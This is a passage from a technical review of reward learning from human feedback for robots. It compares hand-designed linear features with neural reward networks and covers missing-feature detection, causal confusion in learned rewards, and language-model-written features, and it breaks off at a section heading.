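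If the feature list is complete, a feature-based learner does at least as well as the network with these small amounts of feedback, and sometimes better. If the list lacks something the person cares about, the network generally does better. The researchers chose which features to remove, so these tests don't show how often designers forget one.

### Are the features responsible, or the network?

Replacing a linear reward with a network on raw states changes both the inputs and the kind of function the learner fits, which are separate choices. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) fits a weighted sum to features that a designer might write, a network might learn or a language model might suggest. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) instead fits readable decision trees to raw pixels, without hand-crafted features.

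In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) kept the features the same and changed only the reward function. They consulted aerospace engineers to define 30 features of a simulated jet's flight, such as its altitude, roll angle and distance from another aircraft. One function was a neural network with three layers of 256 units. The other was a reward tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features and gives the same reward to every state that reaches the same leaf. For the coffee task, a tree might first test whether the cup is within 10 centimetres of the laptop, and then whether it is tilted by more than 20 degrees.

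The program builds a tree in four steps:

1. It gives each trajectory a score, so that trajectories the teacher preferred more often tend to score higher.
2. It sets each leaf's reward to an average of these scores, weighted by how much time each trajectory spends there.
3. It keeps adding the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences.
4. It removes questions that don't improve the predictions enough to justify a larger tree.

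The finished trees had about 20 leaves, and the network had roughly 140,000 adjustable weights. Both learners received 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. Both used the same planner, which looked ten steps ahead with a model of the jet's motion learned beforehand. Bewley and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times.

They report regret as a fraction, where 0 means the jet flew as well as one that planned with the true reward and 1 means it flew no better than at random.

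| Task | True reward | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another jet | Weighted sum of three features | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase an erratic jet | Four features, with an ideal distance and an altitude limit | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 15 terms, four of them thresholds | 0.014 | 0.050 |

*Median regret over ten repeats.*

The network did better on all three tasks, by 0.036 to 0.120. The negative figure means the jet flew slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest the learned reward may have guided the planner better along the way.

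The method for fitting the tree mattered as much as the choice between tree and network. The tree's regret on Follow was 0.284 with an older rule for choosing questions, which minimises the variation in scores within each leaf. The new rule cut the regret by 0.164, and switching from the improved tree to the network cut it by another 0.120. A weak training procedure can therefore make a class of reward models look inefficient.

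The gap was largest on Follow, where the true reward is simplest. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees fall further behind when the true reward is closer to linear, but say this needs more experiments. Their suggestion makes sense because a weighted sum changes gradually, and a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. A linear learner could have represented the Follow reward exactly, but the study didn't include one.

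Linear learners would have had trouble with Chase, even with the right measurements. The true reward is highest when the jets are 20 units apart, but a single weight on distance can only reward being closer or further away. The designer would have to add a feature for the difference from 20. A tree can represent this preference with two distance thresholds, but the one that Bewley and colleagues examined in detail didn't learn it, as its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. It did learn the altitude limit of 50, and its jet broke that limit in only eight of 500 flights.

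Cutting the budget from 1,000 comparisons to 250 caused no major drop in either learner's performance, and going beyond 1,000 brought little improvement. Watching two 20-second flights in real time takes 40 seconds, so 250 comparisons would take a pilot nearly three hours and 1,000 would take about 11. Both learners also tolerated wrong answers until the error rate reached about 20%. The tree's disadvantage in regret tended to shrink when feedback was scarce or unreliable, as one would expect given the estimation error of a more flexible model. An earlier version of the study, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), contains the same table of results, so it doesn't count as a replication.

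On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the teacher's preferences more accurately than the networks did but had higher regret, so choosing between them by prediction accuracy alone would have led to worse flying on both tasks. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret.

### The same question with real corrections

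Scripted teachers follow a true reward that somebody wrote down, but real people may combine the features in ways that no weighted sum can express. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. The seven designed features included the distance to the goal, how consistently the arm moved and how early an observer could tell where it was going. One model was a weighted sum of these features, and the other was a network with two layers of 64 units.

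Each model had to infer where the person wanted the arm to go. Wang and Fitzgerald measured the mismatch between the predicted goals and the true one, where zero is perfect. Across six ways of turning corrections into comparisons, the weighted sum scored between 1.57 and 2.88, and the network scored between 0.07 and 0.70.

Wang and Fitzgerald trained the models separately on corrections from three stages of the movement, so an average training set contained only about 175 corrections. That was enough for a network with about 4,700 weights to beat a model with seven weights. But the training also used the true goals, which a robot in a home kitchen wouldn't have. They also didn't use the learned scores to control a robot, so the results don't show whether the network would have led to better motion.

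This result is compatible with Mehta and Losey's Cup task, where the network had all the features and lost, because the two studies differ in the ways that matter most for this trade-off. Mehta and Losey allowed 20 inputs and built their simulated people's rewards from the same features that the linear learners received. Wang and Fitzgerald had several times as many inputs, and people's judgements were not guaranteed to be linear in the seven features. Linear models have an advantage under Mehta and Losey's conditions and can lose it under Wang and Fitzgerald's, even when the designer has chosen useful features.

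### Changing the inputs and keeping the network

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) varied the models' inputs instead. All the models were neural networks, and each learned one feature, such as closeness to a laptop, rather than a complete reward. The relational model received quantities the designers had worked out in advance, including the distances from the robot's hand to each object and to the edge of that object's outline. Two graph models received the positions of the hand, the objects and their corners, and had to learn the important relations from those.

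When people taught by moving the robot, all the models eventually learned to keep away from the laptop, but one of the graph models needed more data. When people taught by moving the laptop while the robot repeated the same motion, only the relational model learned a consistent feature, and the graph models marked far too large an area as dangerous. So working out the relations in advance seems to have reduced the feedback needed and made the result more reliable, even with a neural network on top.

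The graph models did better when the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Both kinds of model received information about whether the cup was open, but the laptop had less effect on the graph models' output when the cup was closed. The researchers ran each condition with five random seeds. They also did all the teaching themselves, so ordinary users might need more examples than these tests suggest.

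## Finding and repairing a missing feature

When a linear learner lacks a feature that the person cares about, it fits the person's choices using the features it has. Suppose a robot carries a cup across a table with a laptop on one side and a person on the other. Let a be the cup's distance from the laptop and b its distance from the person, both in units of 10 centimetres and measured relative to the midpoint. The person wants the cup away from both but cares twice as much about their clothes as about the laptop, so the true reward is a + 2b, but the designer programmed only a.

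Moving the cup one unit away from the laptop brings it one unit closer to the person, so b = −a in every question. The true reward is then a − 2a = −a, and the learner ends up with a weight of −1, which implies that the person wants the cup near the laptop.

More answers make the learner more confident in the wrong sign for the weight. Suppose it starts out considering weights of 1 and −1 equally likely, and each question compares two positions 10 centimetres apart. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the position nearer the laptop 73% of the time. After 15 answers, 11 of them for the nearer position, the learner gives the correct sign a probability of 0.09%. After 30 answers in the same proportion, the probability is less than one in a million.

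Then the person moves to the end of the table, where every route passes equally far from them, so b is constant. The cup should stay away from the laptop, but the robot carries it as close to the laptop as it can. The learned reward predicts only 27% of the person's answers in this scene, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, a kind of approximation error. For a similar reason, DemPref's regret rose as it received more answers after Mehta and Losey removed one of its features.

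### Signs to look for

A feature may be missing if the reward's accuracy on held-out answers levels off below what the person's consistency allows. A researcher can measure consistency by asking some questions twice. Someone who picks the better option 88% of the time will give the same answer twice about 79% of the time, if they don't remember their first answer. A complete reward should predict about 88% of this person's answers, so accuracy that levels off at 75% suggests a missing feature.

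The held-out questions need to come from varied scenes. In the cup example, a weight of −1 predicts 73% of the answers in the original scene, the highest accuracy any reward can achieve there. If half the questions come from the second scene, the best weight is zero and accuracy drops to 50%, even though the person answers as consistently as before.

Another sign is a set of answers that no weight vector explains. The simplest case is a person who reliably prefers one of two trajectories with identical feature totals. For larger sets, a computer can search for weights w that satisfy

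w · [Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)] ≥ ε

for every answer, where ε is a small positive number. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use this kind of search to fit weights to error-free answers. If no weights work, either the person made a mistake or the features can't express the preference. Asking the conflicting questions again helps to tell which, because people often reverse a mistake.

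Weights can also shift with the set of questions. If b changes by s whenever a rises by 1, the learned weight on a approaches 1 + 2s:

| When a rises by 1, b | Learned weight on a |
|---|---|
| Falls by 1 | −1 |
| Falls by 0.5 | 0 |
| Stays constant | 1 |
| Rises by 1 | 3 |

The person's preferences are the same in all four rows. Fitting the weights separately to each scene would expose the problem if each scene had enough answers to rule out chance.

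### Confidence estimation

These checks need a collection of answers, but a robot that learns from pushes has to decide after each push whether to change its weights. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) bases this decision on the assumption that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push it straight down. If someone pushes hard to the side and the cup drops slightly, they probably wanted something else.

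The robot first works out how the push would change its path and the feature totals. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same totals, and compares the two:

β̂ = k / [2λ · (size of push² − size of smallest push²)]

Here β̂ is an estimate of the rationality coefficient, k is the number of dimensions in a push (seven for an arm with seven joints) and λ is the weight on effort. For a seven-joint arm with λ = 1, if the person pushes with a force of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, β̂ is about 3.5. If a force of 1 would have been enough, β̂ is about 0.15. A low value means that the robot's features explain the push poorly.

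The robot needs examples to decide how low β̂ must be to indicate a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and collected their pushes, so the researchers knew which pushes concerned a feature the robot had. β̂ was significantly higher for those pushes than for pushes about missing features. Pushes about missing features still changed the totals of the known features, so an ordinary learner would have adjusted the wrong weights.

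The robot uses these examples and the change in features to calculate p, the probability that its features explain a new push. It then multiplies the ordinary rule's weight update by p, so the weights hardly change when p is near zero.

In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each fault appeared once with the relevant feature in the robot's list and once without it. When the feature was missing, confidence estimation led to significantly lower regret than the ordinary rule (p = 0.001), but the difference was not significant when the feature was present. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that disregards a push about the cup's angle still carries the cup at the wrong angle.

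The method therefore limits the damage but does not repair the missing feature. The robot could stop and ask for help, or ask the person to teach the feature directly, as in Bobu and colleagues' later work on feature learning. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) extends confidence estimation to people who steer a robot remotely.

### A missing feature or a noisy person?

Confidence may be low because a feature is missing, because the person is clumsy, or because the Boltzmann model describes their choices badly. More input can help separate these explanations, as another test by Bobu and colleagues shows. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. It compared each demonstration with 1,500 other paths, using 19 sets of weights and nine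 values of β from 0.01 to 100.

More demonstrations raised the robot's confidence when the input was noisy but lowered it when the robot lacked the relevant feature. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. Single demonstrations of keeping the cup close to the table were harder to interpret, because the feature favoured moving the cup down to table height at once and most people lowered it gradually. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot still found the right weights. When people were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, all 12 demonstrations together gave even lower confidence than a single one.

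This worked less well when the researchers changed the starting position. Some people who were trying to protect their clothes also happened to keep the cup well away from the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot became highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. This is the same kind of error as in the cup example, and a confidence score can't catch it because the wrong feature does explain the behaviour. The robot needs situations where the two features don't vary together. Ngui and colleagues' environment edits create some of these, because only the object that moved can explain the feedback.

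Bobu and colleagues warn that a more flexible model makes a missing feature harder to detect. A large class of rewards contains one that can explain almost any single input, so a missing feature looks like slight noise until the robot has seen a lot of varied behaviour. Replacing the linear reward with a network would therefore make missing information harder to detect, although it would also make it less common in some cases.

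*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers the case where the feature is already on the list, but people neglect it while demonstrating because they have too much else to attend to. A neglected feature varies widely between demonstrations, but so does one the person doesn't care about. The robot compares this variation with simulated examples, and when it asks for more demonstrations, it names the features whose importance is unclear, such as distance to a laptop. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than untargeted ones.

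*Asking Smarter Questions* replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. Before choosing the comparisons, the learner keeps its beliefs about well-taught features, discards those about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. In simulation, this improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% with few questions. Both methods assume that every relevant feature is on the list, so they would still learn the wrong reward from a person who cares about something else.

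Sometimes a feature stops working because its object has moved. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a robot that can't explain a push shifts both the original and the corrected path to where the object used to be. If a known feature explains the push there, the robot updates that feature's position instead of learning a new feature. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) addresses a related case, where the form of a known feature changes with the context.

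### Four designed features and a learned one

If the list really is inadequate, a designer can keep it and let a network add to it. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried this in a driving simulator. Their reward was

R = w₁·lane + w₂·speed + w₃·heading + w₄·collision + w₅·learned feature

The first four features were hand-coded. The fifth came from a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and about 600 adjustable weights. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from another car.

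Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 active queries. The researchers used 70 of each driver's answers for training and 30 for validation, then tested the rewards on the same 75 separate questions for every driver. For each driver, they trained 40 networks from different random starting points, kept the five that did best on the validation answers, and averaged their test accuracy.

Accuracy rose by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. Some of these gains are too small to trust individually, since one answer out of 75 changes accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because if the learned feature made no difference, at least 14 drivers would improve by chance in only about one of every 2,000 such studies.

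The exception, user 3, had the highest accuracy with the hand-coded features alone. Other drivers with high initial accuracy also tended to gain little. The extra feature helped most where accuracy had been lowest, as one would expect if the hand-coded features were limiting it.

Adding the learned feature to everyone's reward did some harm, though. With only hand-coded features, the best trajectories were almost identical for all drivers but one, who had chosen many clips of a car going backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied from person to person, and all but user 3's stayed on the road and avoided the other car.

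For user 1, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road and was low near the other car and outside the lanes. The hand-coded features already covered heading, collisions and lanes, so the network seems to have corrected their shapes rather than added a single thing the designers had forgotten. The hand-coded heading feature, for instance, was a sine curve, which falls gently as the car turns away from straight ahead.

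The network received only the distance between the cars, so it valued being ahead of the other car the same as being behind it. When Katz and colleagues added an input based on the gap along the road and the cars' relative speed, the new feature showed that user 1 preferred to be in front. The effect of the extra input varied between drivers.

The choice of questions may also have limited what the network learned. Questions chosen for information gain could be absurd, such as a choice between hitting the other car repeatedly and driving backwards off the road. The researchers therefore showed pairs of trajectories that were each the best possible for some plausible weighting of the hand-coded features. These looked more realistic, but they differed only by accident in anything the four features didn't measure, so a preference about something else could easily have gone unnoticed.

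The study supports adding a small network only when the hand-coded reward predicts a person's answers clearly less well than their consistency allows. A designer could decide this for each person by comparing the rewards with and without the network on the validation answers. Thirty answers are barely enough for this, because at 80% accuracy the standard error is about seven percentage points. The study doesn't show how a reward made entirely of learned features would perform. Katz and colleagues thought it might work well but might also need too much data.

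### Repairs written by language models

More recent methods ask a language model to write the features as code. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this before collecting any feedback, then learn linear weights from comparisons. In simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, their method needed substantially fewer comparisons than a neural reward model trained on real trajectories.

However, each comparison shows two imagined sets of feature totals, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown against more under a looser one. A feature the language model forgot doesn't appear in the question, so no answer can reveal that it is missing. The experiments also can't show how people would respond when a feature is missing, because the answers came from a program or another language model. Before the program answered, the researchers translated the true reward into the learner's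 own features.

ALGAE, a method from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, starts from behaviour the robot gets wrong. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit weights to the demonstrations with the current features.
2. Plan the best trajectory under that reward.
3. If it differs too much from the demonstration, give both to a language model and ask which missing feature explains the difference.
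4. Have the language model write code for that feature and add it to the list.

On a scale where 1 is the best possible reward, ALGAE scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in three grid mazes with new goal positions, and 0.90 with new goal positions on a simulated arm that had to avoid a laptop. The rule for when to stop used the true features in these experiments. A robot in a home wouldn't have access to those features, so a person would have to judge whether its behaviour was good enough.

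Adding features doesn't fix every fault in a feature list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which responds to a spoken or typed complaint by adding, broadening or removing a feature. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", for instance, it might add distance from the laptop, broaden that to all electronics and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The researchers tested FLEX and ALGAE in small grid worlds with different faults in the starting list. Both scored 1.00 when the only fault was a missing feature. When a feature was too narrow, FLEX scored 0.91 and ALGAE scored 0.59. When the list had all three faults, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE scored 0.69.

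Twelve people then used both methods to correct a simulated arm, typing five complaints in a row for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. But the researchers had assigned the preferences, which most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone cares more about the wooden bowl than the laptop, FLEX might remove the one feature they need.

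## Why thousands of comparisons can still produce a wrong reward

A deep reward network that receives the raw state can't lack a feature the way a linear reward can, as long as the state records everything the person cares about. But the state also records many things the person doesn't care about, and several quite different rewards may fit the same answers.

Suppose a robot is learning to feed someone with a spoon. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the person's mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The right reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every trajectory the person judges, −|d| and d are equal, so both rewards predict every answer, and another thousand comparisons of the same kind would not show which is right. But ten centimetres behind the mouth, the right reward is −10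 and the other is +10, so a robot that maximises d will try to push the spoon past the person's mouth.

More than one reward fits the answers. This isn't approximation error, because a network can express −|d|. Unlike estimation error, this ambiguity shrinks with more comparisons only if they cover new states.

More detailed feedback doesn't necessarily help. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell trained networks on the true numerical reward for each step of an expert's behaviour, which is far more information than a comparison provides. In one gridworld, the network's output closely matched the true reward, but the network had learned a different function. In a changed version of the environment, that function would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

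Training a policy makes the problem worse because it searches for the highest predicted reward, including rewards that are high by mistake. Suppose the best behaviour in the data earns a reward of 1, and the policy can also reach 1,000 states outside the data, all with a true reward of zero. If the network's errors in those states are random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest predicted reward among them will typically be about 1.6. Training will steer the policy to that state, even though the errors average zero.

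### Three tasks and up to 52,326 comparisons

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

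The researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced from 0% to 100% of its actions with random ones, which produced trajectories of varying quality. A scripted teacher then compared every pair without making mistakes, giving 780 comparisons from 40 trajectories, 7,140 from 120 and 52,326 from 324. The reward network had two layers, of 128 and 64 units. They measured test accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between held-out trajectories.

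| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
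| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

*Average over three runs, with a million steps of policy training in each.*

With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on each of the three learned rewards scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so poor policy training doesn't explain these results. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under the learned reward and −27 under the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129, respectively.

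The Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but fast-moving joints occurred slightly more often with high rewards in the training data, and the network extrapolated this pattern to speeds far beyond any in the data. The Feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it, because most of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The Itch Scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle near the itch.

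Tien and colleagues emphasise that the policies performed poorly with every amount of data, but the extra comparisons raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, success barely improved and the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The learner also received less information than the number of comparisons suggests. Error-free answers about the 324 trajectories in the largest data set reveal only how those trajectories rank, which takes about 2,240 bits to specify. The smallest data set provides about 159 bits. The largest therefore has 67 times as many comparisons but only 14 times as much information, all of it about the same kinds of behaviour.

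More data worked better for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends mostly on its forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward ranked a bad policy above a better one, but with 52,326 it ranked them correctly. The policy trained on the reward from the larger dataset was still poor, but this time the cause was probably the policy training.

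### Conditions that made the reward worse

Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher, such as joint angles and joint speeds, have no effect on the true reward. Tien and colleagues greatly improved the policy by removing all eight, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding because the network misused a relevant one, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

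Inputs that are pure noise should be easier to deal with. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) describes environments where random numbers make up a large share of the state. Random numbers correlate with the reward only by chance, so the correlation weakens with more data. In Reacher, the correlation between speed and reward came from the trajectories, so more trajectories from the same source would preserve it.

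A teacher who followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of the comparisons, but the resulting policies were much worse than those from an error-free teacher. Collecting more comparisons from the Bradley-Terry teacher seemed to make the policy even worse. Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality, as some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than rewards with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

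These rewards went wrong on the states that policies visited, as measured by EPIC distance from the true reward. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers on the training states (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the visited states (0.164 against 0.130). Enlarging the network from two layers to three layers of 256 units reduced the distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on the training states but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the visited states. Larger networks led to steadily better policies only in Feeding with the largest data set.

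In another Feeding test, Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that describe what happens to the food. Success with the learned reward was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% with those inputs. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, because the true reward still penalised spills during training. So a robot may be able to do a task with sensors that are inadequate for learning the task's reward.

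### The "scratched" feature

In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and isn't pressing too hard. The network's inputs contained everything needed to check these conditions. Tien and colleagues tried more comparisons, larger networks, error-free answers and the removal of irrelevant inputs, but the policy still couldn't scratch the itch. Performance rose sharply when they added a single input, "scratched", which indicated whether the robot had just made a successful scratch.

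To learn this feature, the network has to combine several inputs that matter only in certain contexts. Simpler quantities, such as the distance to the itch, correlate with reward throughout a trajectory, and Tien and colleagues suspect that the network relies on these instead. As evidence, they found that each input's effect on the learned reward stayed almost constant over time, when it should have depended on what the robot was doing.

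This result is strong evidence for hand-specified features because "scratched" adds no information to the other inputs. A designer could compute it in a few lines of code, and a person who can't program may be able to teach the robot such a feature.

### Asking about the robot's current behaviour

If a policy moves into states the person has never judged, the person could judge its new behaviour. Someone who watched the spoon go behind a patient's head would quickly reject the behaviour. Many deep methods already ask for comparisons while the policy trains.

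In each round of a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, and then briefly retrained the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward network's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. The experiment added only 500 trajectories, and the reward network kept its old weights between rounds, which may have preserved earlier mistakes.

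Later evidence is more favourable. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that questions chosen by disagreement between networks were often about places the current policy no longer visited. Their method usually asks only about the ten most recent trajectories. It also draws half of the policy's training experience from recent behaviour and uses SURF's cropping technique. With the same number of answers from a scripted teacher, it clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF in six locomotion tasks and did well in three manipulation tasks. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions were about a mixture of old and new behaviour.

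But a reward that trains one policy well may fail to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for HalfCheetah from a fixed number of comparisons while varying the policy's practice from 1 million to 8 million steps. More practice improved the policy trained alongside the reward. When they then froze the reward and trained new policies from scratch, the new policies did worse when the original policy had practised more. With 8 million steps, most of the compared segments showed good running, so the reward probably gave poor guidance to a new policy that could barely move. HalfCheetah's true reward is almost linear in the network's inputs, so its complexity can't explain the failure.

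These findings are compatible because Hu and colleagues tested the policy trained alongside the reward, while McKinney and colleagues also tested new policies. Comparisons of the policy's current behaviour can be enough for someone who needs a single policy for a single setting and can discard the reward afterwards, but anyone who plans to retrain the robot also needs comparisons that include bad and mediocre behaviour.

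Averaging several reward networks can help with states the data don't cover. In a small two-room environment, McKinney and colleagues found that when they averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. With one network, some new policies did much better and almost as many did much worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 uncovered states, averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce the largest error from about 1.6 to 0.7, below the reward of 1 for the best known behaviour. Real networks often make the same mistakes, so averaging them would help less.

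Penalising the policy for leaving familiar states was less successful. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish training states from new ones and subtracted a penalty based on its output. The policy exploited the classifier's errors too, and performance got worse.

A designer can also start from an imperfect hand-written reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use a neural network to add a correction to such a reward. The teacher compares the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, such as one that imitates human drivers. Training discourages corrections to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. For the other pairs, it favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's.

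This method was tested in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic and a gridworld, with a program answering all the comparisons. It generally needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Some of the other methods got worse or fluctuated as comparisons accumulated. New policies trained on the repaired rewards also worked, although longer training eventually harmed performance in the insulin task.

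### Telling the learner which inputs to ignore

The person can sometimes rule out a false explanation by changing the scene. Ngui and colleagues placed a cup next to a laptop and tried to teach the robot to avoid only the laptop. When they taught by moving the robot, none of their models learned which object mattered, because moving away from one also meant moving away from the other. When they moved the laptop instead, the model with precomputed distances learned approximately the right feature.

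People can also say what matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Their robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the state consists of 19 numbers. A language model reads each instruction and marks which numbers are relevant. During training, the program changes each irrelevant number at random and penalises the reward network if its output changes:

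penalty = sum over irrelevant inputs of |R(state with that input changed) − R(state)|

If the person's position is irrelevant, for instance, the program shifts it and trains the network to give the same reward as before. It can do this as often as needed without another demonstration, so one instruction can supply some of the variety the demonstrations lack.

In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a network that received the instructions without the penalty. On a real arm, it reduced regret by 44.8%, or by 59.4% when the researchers supplied perfect marks. These improvements are relative to another network, and the experiments didn't include a linear learner with the five features that defined the simulated preferences.

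The penalty also tolerates the language model's mistakes better than deleting the irrelevant inputs does. Deletion worked well with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's, because the network can't recover a wrongly deleted input. Given clear instructions, the language model found every relevant number, but about 21% of the numbers it marked as relevant were not. Vague instructions such as "Stay away" were harder. A second step compared the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person meant, and was right 76% of the time on average. With these clarified instructions, the language model still missed about 12% of the relevant numbers.

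Merker and colleagues use a language model for a similar purpose with linear rewards. The model estimates which features are likely to matter, so the robot doesn't waste the person's time asking about the others.

A person can also give a reason with each comparison. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* with a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. In the test, the colours were swapped, so a reward based on colour would favour the wrong cube.

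ReCouPLe represents each trajectory and each reason as a list of numbers. It splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder. If the reason is (1, 0) and the trajectory is (3, 2), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 2). ReCouPLe trains the network so that the first part explains the person's choice and the remainder contributes the same reward to both trajectories.

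| Comparisons per task | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% |

*Accuracy in the picking task after the colours changed.*

With reasons, 200 comparisons gave better results than 2,000 without them. The reduction in comparisons was smaller in the placing task, where 500 with reasons slightly outperformed any number without. In the picking task, a second version of ReCouPLe, with a looser rule for the remainder, did worse than comparisons without reasons when given 200 or 500 comparisons, slightly better with 1,000, and clearly better with 2,000.

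Training on more varied tasks helped even without reasons. A network trained on camera images of the picking task alone chose correctly 16.7% of the time after the colours changed, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on four tasks, two with each colour scheme, raised this to 53.3%, and adding reasons raised it to 96.0%.

People might not need to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy in the picking task was 78.3%, compared with 54.0% for a network trained on that task without reasons. But a program supplied all the answers and reasons, and in these cube tasks it always gave the reason that mattered. A person who gives a wrong or incomplete reason could steer the network towards the wrong feature.

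## Teaching the robot its features before the reward

A programmer can give a robot a feature like "scratched", but most people who use a robot at home won't be programmers. Several methods let them supply features, for instance by moving the robot's arm or judging which of its motions look alike.

With these methods, the robot first learns which features to measure, then how much each one matters. An ordinary demonstration has to teach both at once. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop shows that the laptop matters, and also that they are willing to take a longer route or hold the cup higher to avoid it. The network has to separate the feature from its importance using that single motion.

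### Feature traces

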